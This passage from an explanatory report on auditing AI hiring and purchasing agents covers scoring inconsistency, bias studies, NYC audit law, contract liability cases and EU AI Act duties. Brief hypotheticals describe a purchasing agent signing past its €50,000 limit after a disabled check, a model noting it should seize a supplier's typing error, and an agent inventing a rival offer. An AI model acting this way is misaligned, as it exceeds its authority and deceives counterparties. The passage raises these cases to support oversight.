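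On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologists the same score, 28%. The legal officer's spread of 1.73 points matters most near the pass mark. If a recruiter rejected everyone below 6, some of the ten identical legal officers would get an interview and the others would not.

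When the group set the pass mark at 6 in a second round, Talenteria did not apply it reliably. The software rejected two technologists with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score. Varying scores are hard to avoid when a language model judges a CV, but ordinary code should compare the score with the pass mark. An auditor should test the scoring and the comparison separately.

The scores were also a questionable measure of quality. Both platforms gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written from the text of the job advertisement, even though one of these CVs still contained a placeholder where the degree should have been. Privacy International suggests that the platforms were matching keywords. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, the same scripted answers for the legal officer job scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

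Privacy International's test was small, with two roles and trial accounts. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) acknowledged that AI scores can vary and pointed out that qualified people sometimes disagree about a CV too. The comparison is fair, but Privacy International did not test human recruiters, so nobody knows whether their judgments would have varied more or less than the AI scores. Talenteria has also moved to a newer OpenAI model and now lets recruiters override the score. An override helps only if a recruiter uses it. Reviewers often follow the software's recommendation, and the hiring agent rejects applicants without anyone reviewing the decision.

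The impact ratio would not reveal this kind of error, because random scores can hurt every group equally. An auditor could take 200 past applications, run each through the hiring agent five times in a test environment, and count the applicants it rejects in some runs and selects for an interview in others. A consistent agent could still be wrong, so the auditor would also want qualified people to judge a sample of the rejected applications without seeing the agent's decision.

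### How realistic instructions change the bias

Researchers usually test a language model for discrimination by giving it two copies of a CV that differ only in the name or another sign of race or sex. In early experiments of this kind, an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such an instruction no longer did so in a more realistic test.

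Researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, whether to interview applicants for a job. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. With a simple description of the task, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some versions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Where there was a gap, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

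Removing names did not solve the problem, because the models also responded to the colleges mentioned in a CV, such as Howard University, which is historically Black, or Georgetown University, which is predominantly White. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either, because they gave neutral-sounding grounds for their decisions. The researchers reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by editing the parts of the models' internal activity that tracked race and sex. A company that rents a model through a provider's servers normally cannot make such edits.

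*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar preference in a Japanese setting, where five models scored women higher for jobs in finance and healthcare, even after being told to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%.

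Those versions differed in wording as well as name. The men's résumés used terms such as "technical lead", while the women's used "people manager". For 300 résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same wording and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models acting as a regular recruiter still gave the man a higher estimate, but only one of four acting as a senior expert did. Some of the original gap therefore came from the wording.

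These studies used different models and asked them for different decisions, so they don't show that language models in general favour women or men. An agent could favour women when it books interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them, so an auditor should test each type of decision the agent makes. The auditor should also test for bias on traits other than race and sex. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower after researchers added awards related to disability.

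Most of the models in these experiments are now old, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to current ones. An auditor can learn more from the effect of context. A provider's bias test with a generic prompt is weak evidence about the hiring agent, which works with the company's own instructions, job descriptions and pass marks. The auditor should rerun the test with all of these in place, and again whenever any of them changes.

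### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants, or employees for promotion, must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

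The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it may face a lawsuit under other laws. Publicity was supposed to push employers towards fairer software.

The city's rules also largely let employers decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. The law would appear to cover the hiring agent, because it rejects applicants without anyone else judging them.

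*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and, in late 2023, found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also have used no such tool, decided that theirs was exempt, or hidden the report on their website. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

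Published audits are a poor sample of hiring software because employers could choose what to reveal. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer had removed from its website a report with two ratios below 0.8.

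The figures in the reports also have weaknesses. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that missing demographic data could often hide a violation. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, for a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 100 of another 400 applicants who did not state their sex. In the extreme case where all 400 were women, the true rate for women would be 280 of 800 and the ratio would fall to 0.7, but readers could not tell this from the published 0.9.

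For tools that score applicants, the audits required by law compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers rarely interview half of their applicants. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.0. But if the company interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for using measures that do not match how employers use the tools.

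The city's guidance also allows vendors to combine data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the guidance's sample calculation appears to merge all positions, which would hide the finance jobs in the earlier example.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

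The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, over issues such as the auditor's independence and the data. Neither review covered companies that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint. That refusal matters most because applicants usually cannot know that software rejected them.

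New York's experience is a fair test of an audit requirement with little enforcement that lets employers decide whether they are covered. We can learn little from it about whether audits reduce discrimination, because nobody knows how the tools performed before the law or how those without published audits perform now. An internal auditor can start with a vendor's New York audit, but still needs to know whose applicants it covers, how many had no demographic data, and whether its pass mark is the one the company uses.

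### Promotion, dismissal and scheduling

None of these experiments tested an agent that promotes, dismisses or schedules employees. Local Law 144 covers promotion but not dismissal or scheduling. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* has since required a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment, promotion, termination, task allocation and monitoring as high-risk.

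An auditor can carefully adapt the same comparisons, but promotion decisions often involve few people. If an agent promotes six of 12 eligible men and two of eight eligible women, the women's impact ratio is 0.5, but z is only 1.1. The auditor could combine several years of decisions for the same job, or read all 20 files.

Because dismissals are rare, the four-fifths rule is misleading when applied to the shares of employees who keep their jobs. Suppose an agent picks 20 of 1,000 employees in group A for dismissal and 40 of 1,000 in group B. The shares who keep their jobs are 98% and 96%, a ratio of 0.98, which is well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. Yet employees in group B are twice as likely to lose their jobs, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level (z = 2.6). The auditor should compare the dismissal rates instead.

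An agent that schedules shifts can disadvantage a group of employees without rejecting anyone, by giving them fewer hours or more night shifts over many decisions. For example, a parent who cannot work after 5 p.m. may lose hours because the agent treats every refused shift as unreliability. To detect this, the auditor would need to compare the hours and shifts of employees with similar jobs and availability over several months, and check how the agent recorded their availability.

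## Who is answerable for what the agent agreed or decided?

If an engineer has switched off the harness check and the purchasing agent signs a contract for €80,000 of cardboard boxes, the supplier will want to know whom the contract binds. A lawyer will want to know who is liable, meaning who must pay for any loss, and the board will want to know which employee must explain what happened and correct it. The agent can't be the answer to any of these questions, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it, but the answers can differ. The contract may bind the company, the provider may owe the company compensation for a faulty tool, and the head of procurement may still have to explain why nobody noticed for a week.

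### Contracts that no person read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, covers software that makes contracts. Under section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person, such as a supplier's salesperson. The drafters regarded the software as a tool, so the company's intention to make a contract comes from its decision to program and use it.

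The Act treats a person's mistakes more leniently than software's. Suppose a salesperson types €4,550 instead of €45,500 and the purchasing agent accepts at once. If the agent gave the salesperson no chance to correct the figure, the salesperson may be able to cancel, provided they report the error promptly, return anything they received and have not benefited from the deal. If the agent makes the same kind of mistake, the company using it cannot rely on this rule and usually has to turn to the general law of mistake. An auditor can check whether the agent asks the other side to confirm the price before it signs.

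The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) is more explicit. A model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. This one lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, it attributes each action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who controls the system's operating parameters and who benefits from the action. For the purchasing agent, both factors point to the company rather than the provider, even if the agent runs on the provider's servers. The company may still have a claim against the provider, but the model law leaves that to other rules.

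A company cannot avoid attribution just because the result was surprising. The model law has an optional article on unexpected actions, under which the supplier could not rely on the €80,000 contract if the company could not reasonably have expected the agent to sign it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Both conditions would probably fail, because the company's own engineer switched off the check and a supplier who has never heard of the €50,000 limit has no reason to find an €80,000 order odd.

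An authority limit known only inside the company therefore gives it little protection against the supplier. The company could state the limit in its standard terms, but suppliers would then know how much the agent can spend. The European Law Institute is preparing model terms for automated contracting between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a published working draft that the institute has not yet approved.

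### Whose knowledge counts

Contract law often depends on what a party knew. In many common-law countries, a buyer who knows that the seller has made a fundamental mistake about a term cannot hold the seller to that term. This rule is harder to apply when software made the purchase.

The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own program. In April 2017, a fault cut Quoine's platform off from outside market prices. B2C2's program then used the price its programmer had set for missing data, 10 bitcoin for one ether, and sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

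The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades happened. He had not set the fallback price to take advantage of other people's mistakes, so B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

The majority's approach suits the programs in that case, which were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), but nobody programmed the purchasing agent to accept 45 days from the box supplier. For the agent's decision, a court could look at what the buyer knew when setting the goal, what the person who wrote the instructions knew, or both. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but left the matter to judges. One suggestion during its discussions was that a company's state of mind could show in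 how it designed the system and in the circumstances in which it used the system.

If the company's instructions tell the agent to accept obvious pricing errors before the supplier notices, the supplier has written evidence of bad faith. The case is harder if the log shows that the model itself wrote "this looks like a typing error, accept quickly" and no employee knew. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, this might not count as the company's knowledge. The employees' ignorance could make little difference under Mance's approach, because he would have judged the trade by how it looked to a reasonable person. Either way, the auditor should be able to find out who wrote each version of the instructions, and when.

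### Liability for what the software tells people

A company can be liable for its software's statements even if the software signs no contract. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told a customer that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

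This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is also persuasive for an agent that does more than answer questions. If the purchasing agent told the box supplier about a rival offer that did not exist, the company would struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. The supplier would still have to show that it reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

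### *Mobley v. Workday*

The word "agent" also has an older legal meaning, a person or firm that acts on someone else's behalf. The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor can be an employer's agent in this sense.

Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, says that companies using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. US federal laws against employment discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Workday replied that it only sells software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief in April 2024 arguing that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

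The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let part of *Mobley v. Workday* proceed. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. Her finding relied heavily on how much of the decision the software made, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it intentionally discriminated (Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* summarises each holding). The surviving federal theory was disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for unintended adverse impact.

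The case has since grown in three steps.

- **May 2025.** Judge Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants as well. She wrote that they were "alike in the central way that matters", because they all allegedly had to compete on unequal terms, as People of Color in Tech (2026) reports. Workday said that the ruling relied on allegations, not evidence.
- **March 2026.** She rejected Workday's argument that the federal law against age discrimination does not cover job applicants, but dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim (HR Dive). Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the order much less important than many commentators did.
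- **June 2026.** She allowed amended claims under California's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe the order, and Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, reports that these allegations cover applicants across the country.

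None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminated or whether Workday was its customers' agent. The 2024 order established only that Mobley's allegations would be enough if he proved them. That is narrower than the account in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), which says the judge has already ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer.

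The theory would let applicants sue the vendor as well as the employer. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, told Dunham that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor", though she added that it probably depends on the vendor. If Mobley wins, both could be liable. A vendor whose software applies the employer's fixed criteria, such as a required driving licence, has a better defence than one whose model decides who advances, as the hiring agent clearly does. An auditor should read the contract with the provider to see who pays if an applicant sues, and whether the provider must hand over the evidence the company would need to defend itself.

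### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. For such a system, the provider must manage risks, use suitable data, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also supply technical documentation and make automatic logging possible. The deployer's duties are in European Commission's *Article 26*. Applied to the hiring agent, they would require the company to:

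- use the agent according to the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights;
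- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them.

An employer that uses such a system on its own staff must also inform them and their representatives beforehand. According to *Deployer obligations*, a summary by the Austrian regulator RTR, the provider builds the tools for oversight and the deployer assigns the people. The provider may therefore have failed in its duty if a hiring agent has no pause button, but the deployer has failed if the button exists and nobody at the company is allowed to press it.

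An employer that rents a general-purpose model and builds its own hiring agent around it is normally both the provider and the deployer of that agent. It then has both sets of duties, and cannot pass the provider's duties on to the company that trained the model. The auditor should establish early on whether the company is a provider, a deployer or both.

#### Hiring is on the list and supplier negotiation is not

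The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications" and to evaluate candidates. None of its eight areas covers negotiating with suppliers or buying goods, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. The hiring agent is therefore high-risk, but the purchasing agent is not when it buys boxes from a company.

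The purchasing agent could count as a high-risk system if it also chose freelancers. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that searches for contractors who are natural persons, and a platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers. If procurement used the agent to select a freelance translator, the company could be using a high-risk system without having bought any HR software. An auditor can check for this by listing the agent's suppliers who are individuals.

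Under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a person approve each rejection does not by itself take a system off the high-risk list, because the system's purpose stays the same. Splitting the system into linked agents does not take it off the list either, because the Commission treats agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. Software that only schedules interviews is exempt, but the hiring agent's rejections are still high-risk even though it also books interviews. The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

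#### The new date

The duties for employment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. It left the list of high-risk uses unchanged.

Systems already on the market or in use before the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company that starts using its hiring agent in November 2027 might therefore owe none of these duties at first. That would last until a significant change, which is hard to define for an agent whose model, instructions and tools may all change within a year. Replacing the language model that judges applicants seems likely to count, but correcting a spelling mistake in the rejection email would not. A company relying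 on this exception needs a dated record of every change.

### The right to a human decision

Applicants in the European Union already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so Article 22 clearly covers the hiring agent's rejections.

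A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. All three exceptions are difficult for an employer to rely on. Necessity is hard to show when recruiters could read the applications themselves, and an applicant who fears losing the job may not consent freely. If the company relies on necessity or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article to make necessity easier to show, so an auditor should check which wording is in force.

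Human involvement matters more under Article 22 of the GDPR than under the AI Act. Article 22 does not apply if a recruiter really makes the decision, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. If the recruiter approves every recommendation without reading the application, the decision is still solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws heavily on it. A vendor that scores applicants could be in the same position as the agency, which is a European parallel to the theory in *Mobley*.

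The company must also be able to explain the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula is not enough, and for the hiring agent, "the model gave you 4.9 and the pass mark was 6" would probably not be enough either.

### US state laws

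State laws on automated employment decisions differ in what an employee or applicant has to prove. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and has required them to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. A Texas law that took effect on the same day prohibits AI systems intended to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. A hiring agent with an impact ratio of 0.67 could therefore break the Illinois law but comply with the Texas one.

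California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring decisions since October 2025. They count a third party as the employer's agent if it performs functions such as screening applicants, so they state much of what Mobley has to argue under federal law. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to notify applicants before using automated technology for significant decisions and, in some cases, to let them opt out.

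Colorado passed the broadest of these laws in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess the systems' impact every year. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then took up a narrower replacement, so a compliance plan based on the 2024 text may be out of date. A December 2025 executive order also directed the US Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. An auditor needs a current list of the states where the company recruits and the rules in each.

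### The nearest human

Laws determine which organisation must pay or comply, but they largely leave the company to decide which employee takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a common outcome in which the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame for events they had little control over. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator can protect the system and the organisations behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on operators and pilots who had to take over from automation in confusing conditions.

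Hiring is an ordinary example. Suppose the company responds to a complaint by having a recruiter approve every rejection. If the agent proposes 400 a day, the recruiter has 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. The recruiter did not choose the agent or its pass mark, and sees a score without the reasons for it. If the agent turns out to discriminate, the records will show the recruiter's name beside every rejection. But as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a logged confirmation cannot establish what the person understood or who is legally responsible.

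The usual reply is to name an owner who answers for the agent and has the power to stop it. The owner answers for the decision to keep the agent running, which one person can realistically control, rather than for each of the 400 rejections. The AI Act similarly requires overseers to have authority as well as training. Putting a name on an organisational chart is not enough, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* warns that companies often assume such a chart proves they have assigned oversight.

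A named owner can still become a crumple zone. The power to stop an agent is of little use to someone who doesn't know anything is wrong, and the discrimination described in the previous section was visible only to people who compared hundreds of decisions for each position. The owner may also have good reasons not to use that power. A head of procurement whose bonus depends on the purchasing agent's savings will hesitate to switch it off over a suspicion. No owner at the deployer can correct a fault in the provider's model.

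I think the reply is right only if the owner controls what the company holds them responsible for. The owner needs regular figures on the agent's decisions, time to examine them, and permission to stop the agent without first asking the person whose target depends on it. Executives who approved the agent despite a warning should themselves answer for that approval, as should the engineer who switched off the harness check for switching it off.

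An auditor can test much of this directly by asking the owner to stop a copy of the agent in a test environment, timing how long it takes, and checking what happens to half-finished negotiations and unsent rejections. If the owner has to open a ticket with the IT department and wait until the next working day, the company has named someone who cannot stop the agent when needed.

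## What has to be documented before an audit is possible?

Most audit tests compare the agent with something the company wrote down earlier, although an auditor can time how quickly an agent's owner stops it without any documents. To determine whether a purchasing agent exceeded its authority in June, for example, the auditor needs a record of what that authority was in June. If the auditor has to ask the procurement department in December, the department may describe the authority in a way that fits the contracts the agent has already negotiated.

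### Claims that an auditor can check

Before an audit, the company has to document what it means by a claim such as "Our agent is safe" and which contracts and dates the claim covers. Without this, an auditor could read every contract the agent signed and still not know whether the claim is true. One auditor might object to a single contract for €51,000, while another might object only to fraud. If the company and the auditor settle the definition after seeing the contracts, the company can argue for one that it meets.

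Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four elements before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the decision rule, which determines the verdict that follows from the records.

The list adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Before accepting a job under that standard, an auditor checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

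"A buyer approves every contract above €50,000" sounds much more precise than "our agent is safe", but it also leaves a lot open. It does not settle whether the price includes VAT, whether an approval on the day after signing counts, or whether three related contracts count as one. The company could fill the gaps like this:

| Element | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Purchasing policy, version 7. A buyer must approve the supplier, price and payment term before the agent signs any contract or amendment that would bring the total with that supplier, for the same product family in the preceding 45 days, above €50,000. Prices exclude VAT. Foreign currencies convert at that day's European Central Bank rate. |
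| Actions and period | Every contract and amendment that the purchasing agent signed from 1 April to 30 June 2026 |
| Records and writers | Signed contracts (the e-signature service), approvals (the finance department's approval system), the agent's log (the harness) |
| Decision rule | The claim is true if every contract or amendment that needed approval has a matching, earlier one. It is false if any lacks one. |

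The rewritten claim is "From 1 April to 30 June 2026, a buyer approved every contract and amendment that needed approval under version 7 of the purchasing policy, before the agent signed it." The three scanner contracts for €42,000 each would pass under the original claim but fail under this one, because the second brought the total to €84,000 and no buyer approved it. The decision rule also has to cover missing records, which the next section explains.

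A rewritten claim is often narrower than the original. In Zhao's example, "a person approves every external email" becomes a claim about emails with attachments, in one month, under one version of a policy. A board member who hears that the claim held up should know which version of the claim the auditor checked. The example uses invented records, and nobody has yet measured how well the method catches real violations.

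An auditor can compare two sets of records to check that the hiring agent rejected nobody for lacking a forklift licence they had uploaded. But the claim that the agent treats applicants fairly has to be replaced with a measurable one, such as a minimum impact ratio for each position with enough applicants. The replacement leaves out part of what people mean by fairness, so the company should choose it openly and in advance.

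### The documents to ask for

The auditor should ask for ten documents about each agent. The entries below are examples of what they might contain.

| Document | Purchasing agent | Hiring agent | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Owner, start date, provider | The same, plus its high-risk status under the AI Act | Deployer |
| Purpose | Buys goods from companies, does not choose freelancers | Screens applicants for warehouse and finance jobs, does not handle promotions | Deployer |
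| Authority limit | €50,000, payment in 30 to 60 days | The grounds on which it may reject someone | Deployer |
| Model and prompt versions | Model version, negotiation instructions | Model version, screening instructions, pass mark | Provider for the model, deployer for its own instructions |
| Tools and permissions | Reads old contracts, sends email, signs | Reads applications, sends rejections, books interviews | Both |
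| Data sources | Past contracts, price indices | Applications, job descriptions | Deployer, but provider for training data |
| Test results | Requests it cannot fulfil within budget | Impact ratios, repeated runs of the same CV | Both |
| Known failures | Mistakes quarterly prices for annual ones | Misreads CVs with two columns | Both |
| Change history | Every change to the limit, model or tools, with dates | The same, plus every change to the pass mark | Both |
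| Stopping procedure | Who may stop it, what happens to open offers | Who may stop it, what happens to unsent rejections | Deployer, with the provider's help if it hosts the agent |

Authority limits need the most careful documentation because the auditor compares every decision with them. The document should record each limit's dated history, who may change it, and whether the company enforces it in the harness or only in the model's instructions.

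The hiring agent needs an authority limit too, although no money is involved. The company might let it reject applicants who lack a required licence or score below 6. A recruiter would decide about anyone who asks for a disability adjustment or whose CV the software cannot read.

The list of versions is useful only if it matches the agent that actually ran. To check this, Zhao would compare the model, tool descriptions and controls in the agent's run records with the documented versions.

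Test results can look better than they are. Zhao reran a benchmark for detecting agents that have more permissions than their tasks need. One set of detection rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while a trivial rule that flags every agent scored 0.601. The detection rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across six data sources, and on two of them the rules did slightly worse than flagging every agent. A company should therefore ask for separate results for each data source, the score of a trivial baseline, and the version the provider tested.

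To calculate the hiring agent's impact ratios by race, the company needs data that EU law treats as sensitive. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act let deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias if this is strictly necessary. The company must record why other data would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It should keep the calculated ratios and a description of the method, since a later auditor may be unable to repeat the calculation.

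### What the company must get from the provider

A deployer cannot find out on its own which version of a hosted model ran on a given date, what data it was trained on, or which failures other customers have reported. If the provider also runs the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, the provider may have the only log of what the agent did.

Record-keeping has to start with the agent's builder, because a deployer cannot log tool calls that the software does not expose. The builder should have the software record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and, where possible, the plans the agent considered and rejected. The deployer then decides how long to keep the log, who may open it, how to protect it from alteration, and which events trigger an alert. The company that trained the model should give notice of significant changes, such as further training. If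 several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

A deployer should secure its side of this in the contract, before it signs and loses most of its bargaining power. The most useful clauses would give it:

- the exact model version, and notice of any change early enough to repeat the tests;
- a complete export of the logs, including after the contract ends;
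- the provider's test results and known failures, with prompt notice of new ones;
- access to documents, staff and a test copy of the agent, for its internal auditors or an auditor it appoints;
- a promise that the provider will obtain the same information from its own suppliers, including the company that trained the model.

A small customer may not get all of this documentation from a large provider. The customer can still give the agent less authority, and its auditor can report which claims nobody can check.

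The AI Act will strengthen some companies' position with their suppliers. If an employer counts as the provider of its own hiring agent, Article 25 requires it and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the employer needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's amendments made breaches of this duty subject to possible fines.

Article 25 also covers a company that turns its purchasing agent into a tool for selecting freelancers and thereby becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that buys a finished hiring agent, or uses the purchasing agent only to buy boxes, has no right to either under this article and has to rely on its contract.

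### Documents and logs under the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems such as the hiring agent. The provider must prepare the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*. The contents required by the European Commission's *Annex IV* begin with the system's purpose, version, relation to earlier versions, and the other software it interacts with. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells also lists limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight measures and changes during the system's life, and gives a retention period of ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

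This documentation covers much of the table above, but it is meant for regulators and the bodies that assess compliance. A customer that wants to read it should ask for it in the contract.

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article prescribes specific fields, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain biometric systems, and none for hiring. A hiring agent's log could therefore include every rejection but omit the pass mark, leaving an auditor unable to tell whether the agent had applied it correctly. Zhao similarly criticizes the article for requiring logs without naming the records that would settle a particular claim.

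Article 26 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's website, requires the deployer to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is too short for an annual audit. If the hiring agent rejects an applicant on 10 January and the company deletes the log on 10 July, an auditor who arrives in December cannot examine the decision. The company should keep its logs until after the next audit and the deadline for legal claims, as far as data protection law allows. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, which is another reason to put log exports in the contract.

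### The US draft templates

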